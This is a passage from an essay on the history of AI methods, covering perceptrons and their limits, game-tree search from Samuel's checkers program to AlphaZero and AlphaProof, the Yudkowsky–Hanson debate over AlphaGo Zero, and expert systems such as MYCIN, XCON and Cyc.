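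The laboratory held a press demonstration of the Mark I itself on 23 June 1960, according to SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported how well it worked in tests in which the trainers taught it to respond to one kind of target and then showed it other things as well.

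| Target | Targets it responded to | Other images it responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Letter X, among nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X-shaped cross, among simple shapes and textures | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| Circle, among simple shapes and textures | 79 of 79 | 57 of 199 |
| Ship against a cluttered background | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Aircraft inside a protective wall | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

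The machine found nearly every target but raised many false alarms. It took every E and every O for an X, and 17 of 24 squares for circles. Murray could reduce the errors with some training on what to ignore and four looks at each image. The machine then found the cross six times out of six and raised no false alarms in 30 trials. When a second shape or texture overlapped the crosses, it found only 60% of them.

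Recognising the ships and aircraft was easier than it sounds, because the images were silhouettes that always appeared upright. The Mark I couldn't register shades of grey, so Murray's team traced outlines from aerial photographs and filled them in. The most surprising success was with a regular grid of dots representing the tanks of an oil depot. The machine recognised the grid at any rotation, and usually when it was 20% larger or smaller than in training. At 60% of the training size, it recognised the grid only 40% of the time.

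This was a good result for a machine with 512 weights, but it still needed training. By 1962 Rosenblatt had reported that perceptrons of this kind failed to organise themselves usefully without a trainer, except in unusual conditions.

### Exclusive-or

Some simple tasks are impossible for a perceptron whose inputs go straight to the response unit. Exclusive-or is the standard example. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and the answer should be yes if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the unit answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. It then has to satisfy four inequalities:

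- Both inputs 0, answer no: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first is 1, answer yes: w₁ > t
- Only the second is 1, answer yes: w₂ > t
- Both inputs 1, answer no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The second and third inequalities together give w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth. No weights satisfy all four inequalities, so more training can't help.

IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* explains the same fact with a graph. The four input pairs are the corners of a square, and the two that need a yes are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. A task is linearly separable if such a line exists or, with more inputs, if a flat surface can separate the two groups.

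Exclusive-or was less of a problem for Rosenblatt's actual machines, because they had association units. An association unit that turns on only when both inputs are 1, with a weight of −2, solves it, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt proved in 1962 that a perceptron with enough association units can represent every possible classification, and remarked that one without them can't. But his construction uses a separate unit for every possible input pattern. For the Mark I's 400 photocells, that would be 2⁴⁰⁰ units, or about 10¹²⁰.

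### Parity and connectedness

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert asked how much of the picture each association unit needs as input. They defined the *order* of a task as the smallest k for which a perceptron can do the task with association units that each take input from at most k points. Exclusive-or has order 2. A task of low order suits a perceptron because it can divide the work among many simple units.

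Parity, the question of whether a picture has an odd number of black points, has the highest order possible. Suppose a perceptron computes it for n points with units that each look at k of them. Rearranging the points doesn't change the right answer, so averaging the response unit's total over all rearrangements still gives correct answers. The averaged total depends only on the number m of black points and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, this polynomial has to cross the threshold n times, once for each change between even and odd. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be n, which means at least one unit has to look at the entire picture.

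Connectedness, whether a figure is all in one piece, seems more like something a vision system should handle. One example is a figure made of three long parallel bars, with a short stroke at each end that joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is connected if the two strokes go in opposite directions, but if they go in the same direction, one bar is left loose.

Suppose each association unit takes input from only a small patch, so that none covers both ends. Units near the left end contribute L₁ to the total if the left stroke goes up and L₂ if it goes down. Units near the right end contribute R₁ or R₂ in the same way, and the rest of the total is constant. To classify the figures correctly with some threshold t, the perceptron needs L₁ + R₂ > t and L₂ + R₁ > t for the two connected figures, and L₁ + R₁ ≤ t and L₂ + R₂ ≤ t for the two disconnected ones. Adding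 each pair shows that L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂ would have to be both greater than 2t and no greater than 2t. Classifying the figures is an exclusive-or problem whose two inputs are too far apart for any unit to combine. Minsky and Papert also proved that even if units can take input from points anywhere in the picture, the order of connectedness grows without limit as the picture gets larger.

Rosenblatt had described related weaknesses seven years earlier. A perceptron trained on circles and triangles in the upper half of its view couldn't tell them apart in the lower half. To add up a million digits, a perceptron would need a unit for every possible sequence of that length, whereas a person keeps a running total.

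The Mark I's record was therefore less varied than it looked. Letters, ships and oil depots are very different, but the machine could handle them all by adding up many small clues, each counting for or against the target regardless of the others. The association units' responses to the patterns it learned to classify were linearly separable. Its successes were therefore far from independent evidence, and Murray's tests included nothing like parity or connectedness, which could have exposed this limit.

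### The dead end that wasn't

Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, and they applied to perceptrons with one layer of trainable weights. They offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to several such layers would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important problem. Many people nevertheless took their book as proof that neural networks had failed. According to IISc Connect, the book started a long lull in research and funding, and Rosenblatt's death in a boating accident in 1971 deepened it.

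The sociologist Mikel Olazaran disputes that the mathematics settled the matter. In a 1996 article, he argues that the "official" verdict, that progress was impossible and researchers had to abandon the approach, came from the rise of symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit symbols and rules. As symbolic AI became an established field, with its own authorities and control over resources, its researchers needed to justify it, and the verdict helped. Researchers closer to the work interpreted the same results differently. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history. Papert complained in *One AI or Many?* that the standard version cast him in a story with "fairytale resonances".

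Olazaran's explanation seems right about the size of the reaction, since no theorem ruled out deeper networks. But there was also a technical obstacle. To train an earlier layer, one has to know how each of its units contributed to the error. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually left the output the same and didn't show which direction would reduce the error. His 1962 book contains a "back-propagating error correction procedure" that avoids this problem by changing earlier units partly at random. His colleague Carl Kesler tried it on simulated networks with 20 or 50 association units, and it sometimes helped.

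Researchers later solved this by replacing the on-off units with smooth ones. The chain rule then gives ∂L/∂w, the effect of each weight on the error, layer by layer, backwards from the output. This method, called backpropagation, supplies the slopes that gradient descent needs. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematics in 1970, and Paul Werbos described its use for training networks in 1974. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Networks trained this way solve exclusive-or easily, and by the end of the decade they could read handwritten ZIP codes. Today's language models are also trained with backpropagation.

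Parity remained hard to learn. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent does badly at learning the parity of an unknown subset of many inputs. Neural networks succeeded anyway because the tasks people cared about seldom depend on anything like parity. The limits Minsky and Papert found were real, but they were a poor guide to how useful neural networks would become.

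The 1986 paper came 28 years after the claims of 1958, and the ImageNet result of 2012, the first of the broad successes, came 54 years after them. The delay after 1986, like the long wait for convolutional networks to succeed, was due more to limited resources than to missing ideas. The neuroscientist Rishikesh Narayanan recalls in IISc Connect that researchers in the 1990s hesitated to add a single neuron because their machines could hardly handle the extra computation. Networks descended from the perceptron now translate speech and summarise scientific papers, as Rosenblatt speculated they might. A forecaster who trusted his approach in 1958 would have been right about the method but could have been wrong about the date by half a century.

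## Search in game-playing programs

Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* compared two ways to make a machine learn. Samuel expected randomly connected networks to lead eventually to general-purpose learning machines, but thought practical ones were a long way off. He considered a program designed to learn one specific thing to be within reach, although someone would have to reprogram it for each new application. He wrote such a program for checkers. Its learning was specific to the game, but it chose its moves with a search procedure that works for many games.

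### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A game-playing program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning. It then works backwards using a method called minimax, which assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. For example, if the program looks two moves ahead and has three possible moves, each with three replies, it gives each move the lowest score among its replies and plays the move with the highest score.

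| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 6, 9 | 2 |
| C | 1, 4, 7 | 1 |

The program plays move A because it guarantees a score of at least 3. Move B could lead to the highest score, 9, but the opponent would never allow it.

The program can reach the same decision without scoring all nine positions. Move A guarantees it a score of 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so B can't be worth more than 2, and the program skips the other replies. It drops C after one reply for the same reason, having scored five positions in total. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. In deeper trees, the program tracks alpha, the score it can already guarantee itself, and beta, the score the opponent can already hold it to. It abandons any line of play whose score would fall outside that range. Pruning never changes the score that minimax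 would find.

The saving depends on the order. If the program looked at C first, then B, then A, and took the highest-scoring reply first each time, it would have to score all nine positions. With b moves in every position and a search d moves deep, plain minimax scores b^d positions. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed that with perfect ordering alpha-beta needs only

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. This is roughly b^(d/2), because the program has to consider all of one side's moves but only one good answer to most of them. In chess, with 35 moves per position, a search six moves deep shrinks from 1.8 billion positions to 85,749.

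Real programs come close to this. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) tested strong programs for chess, Othello and checkers. When some move could end the search of a position early, the first move the program tried did so more than 90% of the time, except near the bottom of the tree. The programs found most of these good first moves through shallower searches they had just finished. Earlier researchers had reported chess programs that searched only 1.2 to 2.2 times the theoretical minimum.

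Alpha-beta works for any game in which two players with opposed interests take turns and nothing is hidden or left to chance. But even with pruning, a program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it has to rely on its evaluation function. In the twentieth century, programmers put most of a program's knowledge of the game into that function.

### From checkers to Deep Blue

Samuel's evaluation function was a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and the freedom to move. His program learned the weights partly by playing against a copy of itself. It compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. The look-ahead score is usually more accurate because it is based on positions nearer the end of the game, so the program adjusted its weights to bring the original score closer to it. After 28 games it was approaching the standard of a better-than-average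 player.

By 1967 the program also used alpha-beta pruning. Samuel calculated in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that with eight moves per position and perfect ordering, the program could look ten moves ahead in about five minutes. Without pruning, the same search would take more than 1,000 hours. The world champion won all four games he played against it by mail in 1965, though he drew one hurried game in person. The program could weigh features but not invent them, and Samuel reported no progress on that problem since 1959.

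IBM's Deep Blue had the same division of labour on a far larger scale. It beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe a machine with 480 special chips that averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. Alpha-beta and several of its refinements would have worked in other games, but nearly everything else was specific to chess:

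- Each chip generated moves with an 8 by 8 grid of circuits, in effect a chessboard made of silicon.
- The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features, and people had designed and tuned most of them by hand.
- Four grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions.
- A summary of 700,000 grandmaster games steered the program towards moves that strong players had favoured.
- A database gave the correct result for every position with five or fewer pieces.

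Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. The team concluded that the program's search was good enough and spent most of the following year on the evaluation function, often adding features to fix particular mistakes. A rook normally gets little credit for a column that its own pawn blocks, but one new rule gave it about half the credit for an unblocked column if the pawn might soon capture another pawn and clear the way. Campbell and colleagues considered this rule critical in the second game of the rematch.

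This explains why the victory did so little to advance other abilities. Knowledge about rooks and pawns is useless for translating a letter, and the chips could only play chess. The general part of the system was decades old. Deep Blue also succeeded at only one task, so it did not support premise 1. In *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, DeCoste argued that the matches did matter for AI, partly because they set a baseline that researchers would have to use to justify more complex approaches. That was useful to researchers, but a baseline in chess is little evidence of how hard other tasks are.

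Go showed how limited the approach was. A player has around 250 moves to choose from, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that nobody managed to write good rules of thumb for it. Without a good evaluation function, a program can't reliably judge the positions it reaches, even with a deep search. Go programs didn't reach professional strength until 2015, 18 years after Kasparov's defeat.

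### AlphaZero's loop

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which reached that level, began by studying human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 entirely by playing against itself. Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, which did the same in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. It repeats four steps:

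1. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A tree search tries out 800 continuations. At each step it picks the move with the highest Q + c·p·√N/(1 + n). Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, n is how often it has tried the move, N is how often it has tried all the moves together, and c is a constant. The search therefore favours moves that have gone well, moves the network likes and moves it has hardly tried.
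3. The program chooses its move with probabilities π, in proportion to how often the search tried each one. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. This brings v closer to the actual result and p closer to the search's choices.

For example, the network might give three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the search finds that the first move leads to a bad position a few turns later, it may try the three moves 200, 560 and 40 times, so π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. After training on many such cases, the network will tend to favor the better move before any search, so the next search will start from a better guess. Samuel's program also learned from its own look-ahead, but AlphaZero's network learns which features of a position to use.

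Silver and colleagues then had AlphaZero play 100 games against a leading program in each game.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero made up for the difference because its network evaluated positions better. The short training times are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips generated the training games, and nine hours on that many chips is about five years on one. Chess programmers complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero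 won 155 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero's results are much better evidence for the generality step than Deep Blue's victory. AlphaZero used the same network design and nearly all the same settings for all three games. The main difference was the amount of randomness added to the search, which depended on the typical number of legal moves in each game. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong, so it is an exception to the trade-off that Newell described. But each game still needed its own trained model, as with DeepMind's earlier Atari system.

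AlphaZero's search used the exact rules of each game to work out what every move would lead to. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, replaced those rules with a learned model. One network turned the current position into a list of numbers, another predicted how a move would change those numbers and what reward it would bring, and a third gave the move probabilities and expected result. The search used only these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and set a new record on 57 Atari games, with some settings changed between the board games and Atari. It still needed the real game to determine which moves were legal in the current position and who had won.

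### What the successes relied on

All these programs relied on a clear score, so nobody had to judge whether a game had gone well. They also had to predict what their moves would lead to, using rules that people supplied or, in MuZero's case, rules simple and stable enough to learn. The self-taught systems also needed practice games that were easy to generate in nearly unlimited numbers. Someone who played ten games of chess a day would take about 12,000 years to play as many as AlphaZero did in training. Deep Blue needed less practice because people supplied its chess knowledge.

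Samuel had chosen checkers for some of these reasons. In 1959 he listed its definite goal and its definite, known rules among the features that made it suitable, and added that many economically important problems lack such rules. A company negotiating a merger can't be sure how the other side will respond, may not know for years whether the deal was a good one, and gets only one attempt.

Later research has somewhat reduced the amount of practice needed. In 2021, EfficientZero, a program based on MuZero, exceeded the typical human score on a set of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each. Those games still displayed a score and could be restarted without penalty.

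### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had begun in 2008. They disagreed about whether a single AI system could improve fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected broad ability to require a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised components from different companies. Yudkowsky thought a system's basic design, or architecture, mattered far more.

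Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the program as evidence for his side of the debate. DeepMind had simplified the design by merging two networks into one and had discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries, yet the program got stronger. It passed human level after three days of self-play, without a market of specialised suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but he argued that if general ability depended on many specialised parts, progress even on narrow systems should not look like this.

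Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Programs that sort lists or fit lines to data far outperform people and are useful in almost every field, but all these tools together had not come close to AGI. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. He argued that most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and that managing this complexity is usually the hard part. He suggested looking at the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, of which the human brain was arguably the only example.

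I think Hanson had the stronger argument, given the evidence available in 2017. Go meets every condition that makes self-play work, so a simple method could succeed there even if simple methods were not enough elsewhere. The result was evidence against the idea that strong play requires accumulated human knowledge, but only where a program can generate its own experience.

In the discussion, someone suggested that a fairer test would be a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this would be among the most relevant kinds of evidence. Since then, the evidence has shifted towards Yudkowsky's view. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple design with a lot of compute beat many specialised programs. Language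 matters more to this argument than another board game would, because it has no fixed rules or final score.

### Was the search itself built-in knowledge?

DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disagreed in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treated any mind or program as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. AlphaGo Zero had plenty of the first three. Its programmers supplied the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board, the convolutional layers and a procedure that exploited the board's symmetry, none of which the program learned by playing.

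Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with the Atari system, which had neither the rules nor a tree search. He assumed that the Atari system could not have mastered Go unaltered, and suspected that DeepMind had tried it and not reported the failure, though he had no direct evidence. If he was right about Go, the rules and tree search must explain part of AlphaGo Zero's success. He concluded that its method would probably work for other two-player games with opposed interests, no chance and no hidden information, but that the results did not show it would work beyond them. He noted that poker had required different methods.

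Tree search is a method and contains no knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues listed what they had built into AlphaZero, including the rules and the grid-shaped input, but they used the same search for chess, shogi and Go. The inference to closeness to general intelligence requires a short method that works on many tasks, and a few lines of tree search can be part of one. The method doesn't have to start with no built-in assumptions, which the no-free-lunch theorems rule out anyway.

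DeepMind later removed several items on Marcus's list. AlphaZero dropped the symmetry procedure and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. MuZero no longer needed the rules for its search, and it handled both board games and Atari games. Marcus had expected that handling both would require more built-in machinery than handling either group alone. In 2023 DeepMind published Student of Games, a single method that played chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. It was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go, so in this case the extra generality reduced playing strength.

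Marcus's point about range still holds. Tree search is useful only if a program can predict the results of its actions several steps ahead, and small errors in those predictions add up. He was also right that the trained models are less flexible than people. In his example, a person who knows Go can play on a board of another size, try to lose on purpose or say whether black has more stones, whereas AlphaGo Zero might have needed retraining even to change its board size.

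### From games to mathematics and code

The same method has since worked on problems outside games, after researchers found ways to define moves and a score for them. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for faster ways to multiply matrices. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, it found a method that uses 47 multiplications, two fewer than the previous best. AlphaDev (2023) treated each computer instruction as a move and rewarded programs that were correct and fast. It found faster routines for sorting very short lists, and engineers added them to a widely used C++ library.

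AlphaProof (2024) applied the same idea to mathematical proof. It works in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A position is the list of statements left to prove, a move is a step of the proof, and the program wins when the list is empty. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves, a search tries them, and the network learns from the proofs that succeed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and the program took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get nine hours in total.

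A program that plays a game against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, but a theorem-prover needs a supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. For AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal ones. When AlphaProof got stuck on a hard problem, it could also train on many variations of it.

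Other developers kept AlphaZero's practice and automatic scoring but dropped its tree search. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model (2025) by having it attempt mathematics and programming problems and rewarding correct answers. Its researchers also tried a tree search like AlphaZero's but gave up on it, because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game and they couldn't train a network to judge unfinished answers reliably. This suggests that tree search was a less general part of AlphaZero's method than learning from attempts that a computer can score, which has spread much further.

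As with games, a computer can easily check proofs and programs, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. AI coding agents have improved most on tasks of this kind. For other tasks, developers can have another model grade the work, but training then rewards whatever the grader scores highly, even when the grader is wrong. Some tasks have a reliable test that is too slow to repeat millions of times. A clinical trial, for example, shows fairly clearly whether a drug works, but it takes years.

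## Expert systems

Expert systems, the best-known AI programs of the 1980s, needed neither AlphaZero's kind of practice nor an automatic score. This suited them to fields like medicine, where doctors treating a serious infection can't restart the case to try another drug, and often have to choose one before the laboratory has identified the cause. The builders of these systems interviewed specialists and wrote their knowledge down as rules, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to each case. The engine was simple and contained no knowledge of any particular field. It looked like a general method because it gave good advice in fields as different as medicine and structural engineering.

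### How MYCIN worked

Researchers at Stanford began MYCIN in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections, and later extended it to meningitis. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the team's book on the project, gives its size as 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables. One rule, slightly simplified, was:

*If the organism is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and fails to hold the dye in a standard staining test, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.*

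The engine used backward chaining, which means it started from the question it had to answer and worked back to the facts it needed.

1. To identify the organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about the organism's identity.
2. It treated each condition in those rules as a new question, such as whether the organism is rod-shaped.
3. If other rules could answer that question, it applied the same procedure to them.
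4. If no rule could, it asked the doctor.

A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. To avoid silly ones, the engine first checked whether it had already found one of a rule's conditions to be false. The team also added a rule that male patients are not pregnant, so the program could drop any reasoning about pregnancy once the user had entered the patient's sex as male.

The 0.6 in the Bacteroides rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors A and B, the combined factor is

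A + B − AB.

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 therefore give 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty, and the second closes half of it. When the evidence conflicts, a later version of the formula divides A + B by one minus the smaller absolute value, so 0.6 and −0.5 give 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

The formula treats the two pieces of evidence as independent. If both rules depend on the same fever, 0.8 is too high. Twenty weak rules with factors of 0.2 would bring almost any diagnosis to 0.99. The team tried to derive certainty factors from probability theory but later conceded that the derivation was flawed. In practice, the numbers mixed the likelihood of an infection with the danger of leaving it untreated. The numbers still worked because MYCIN only had to identify a group of likely causes. The specialists needed no more than four or five levels of certainty, and it made little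 difference whether a rule had a factor of 0.7 or 0.8.

### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the team added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

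| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The best faculty member scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. Such a small gap over ten cases shows that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. The scores were modest partly because the raters disagreed. In one case, most approved of MYCIN's drugs for tuberculosis, but two found the prescription unacceptable.

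The treating doctors did as well as MYCIN on two of the three measures, partly because they prescribed more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of those. MYCIN was more selective and still never missed a treatable cause.

### One engine, many fields

In 1974 Bill van Melle, a member of the team, replaced MYCIN's medical knowledge with 15 rules from a Pontiac service manual for finding faults in a car horn. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine*, another chapter of the team's book, reports that the engine could use these rules, although in a few places the code turned out to use "organism" to mean "cause". MYCIN without its medical knowledge became EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN".

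People then used EMYCIN to build PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests; CLOT, which diagnosed bleeding disorders; and GRAVIDA, which dealt with complications of pregnancy. Others built systems for electronics, tax advice and software consulting. *Experience Using EMYCIN* (Bennett and Engelmore, 1981) describes SACON, the system furthest from medicine. SACON advised engineers on how to set up a program that simulated stresses on structures such as bridges and aircraft wings, and that normally took a year to master. In a demonstration, SACON asked 26 questions about the wing of a Boeing 747, then recommended a type of analysis and a list of settings, including a check for metal fatigue. EMYCIN's engine needed no significant reprogramming.

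A forecaster in 1981 could have made a better case for premise 1 with EMYCIN than with GPS. EMYCIN's method was at least as simple as GPS's, and it had matched specialists on one hard task in a blind test.

The most famous commercial system came from a different group. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers made to order from many parts, and some orders left out essential parts or combined parts that wouldn't work together. After several attempts to automate the checking had failed, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, which DEC called XCON. McDermott explained in *The Formative Years* that it corrected each order and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. XCON also used if-then rules, but it chained forwards, starting from the order and adding parts until the design was complete. DEC used it regularly from January 1980. According to a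 university course page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year.

Other companies followed. Buchanan's *Expert systems* (1986) listed about sixty systems in field tests or routine use. IBM soon had 50 of its own, and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that the manager in charge expected the number to double each year for the next few years. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, in nearly every area of business. The survey relied on publications, and companies seldom publish their failures, so we can't use it to determine what share of projects succeeded.

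### Where the power came from

Edward Feigenbaum led much of Stanford's work on expert systems and drew from it what became known as the knowledge principle. The encyclopedia article *Expert system* quotes him as saying that intelligent systems "derive their power from the knowledge they possess" rather than from their inference schemes. This differed from the approach of GPS, whose makers had tried to get power from the procedure.

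The MYCIN work supports him. The team found that backward chaining gave advice of the same quality as other ways of applying the same rules, so changing the engine would have made little difference. But the program couldn't give advice without relevant rules. In a sample session from the EMYCIN manual, the user has entered a single rule, about payroll problems, and then asks for advice on an inventory problem. The program asks its usual questions and replies that it can't reach any conclusion.

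If Feigenbaum was right, success in many fields is poor evidence for the generality step. It shows that specialists in many fields can express part of their knowledge as rules. That was a real discovery, but the inference engine contributed only a convenient way to use the rules.

Even as a way to use rules, EMYCIN had limits. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls its generality "strongly bounded" and compares it with the earlier attempt to build a general problem solver. EMYCIN suited problems that involve weighing a fixed set of data and choosing from a list of possible answers, such as MYCIN's 120 organisms. It was poorly suited to planning, design and patients whose condition changes from hour to hour. Part of MYCIN's own task also fell outside these limits, because choosing a combination of drugs involved too many comparisons for ordinary rules, so the team wrote special procedures for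 it.

### Brittle rules and their upkeep

The MYCIN team never tried the program on hospital wards and had largely stopped developing its medical knowledge by 1978. Some of the causes had little to do with how well it reasoned. Few doctors wanted to type answers to 50 questions, and the program ran only on expensive research computers.

MYCIN's reasoning also failed just outside the knowledge people had given it. The computer scientist John McCarthy told the program that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and it accepted this. He also pointed out that for a patient with cholera it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. That would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would likely die of dehydration first.

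The rules left out the reasons behind them. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but it did not include the reason, that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can make an exception to save a child's life. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik explained in *Expert Systems* (1986) that most practical systems relied on "canned" tactics because programs that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large problems.

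Getting the rules out of specialists was slow too, and the MYCIN team called it the critical bottleneck. They tried to let doctors enter knowledge without a programmer's help, but this largely failed in complex fields. They also considered having the program read journal articles, but concluded that simplifying the articles for it would take as much thought as writing the rules. When specialists disagreed, the best solution the team found was to put one person in charge of the knowledge base as its "czar".

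People had to keep working on an expert system after it was finished. MYCIN's designers expected its knowledge to change, so they kept the rules separate to let people edit them one by one, as van Melle explained in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. Changing a system became harder as the number of rules grew. XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. By 1987 it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year, according to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. XCON still performed well, but it had become so hard to change that DEC developed a new rule language for its successor.

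DEC's Stephen Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. He recounts in *R1 And Beyond* that DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC later gave new maintainers a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

Business problems also contributed to the industry's decline. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, covers market size, company leadership and the lack of standards, as well as the difficulty of capturing expertise. Many small systems remained useful, and rules like theirs became an ordinary part of business software.

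### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought more knowledge would cure brittleness. MYCIN accepted McCarthy's male patient because it contained too little knowledge about the human body, and no medical specialist would think to mention such things in an interview. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that specialists take for granted, such as that people can't be in two places at once and that they stop buying things when they die. A program with no special rule for a case could then fall back on general ones.

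Lenat also expected the work to become easier, because new knowledge could build on what Cyc already had. He hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn most of the rest by reading.

That didn't happen. By the time Lenat died in 2023, his company, Cycorp, had spent roughly 2,000 person-years on Cyc and given it tens of millions of statements. Cyc had paying customers, including hospitals, and could explain its conclusions step by step. But people still had to write much of the knowledge for each new application. A general theorem prover was also too slow with so many statements, so the company added more than 1,000 special-purpose reasoning modules. In a paper with Gary Marcus that year, Lenat proposed combining Cyc with language models, which had acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it down as rules.

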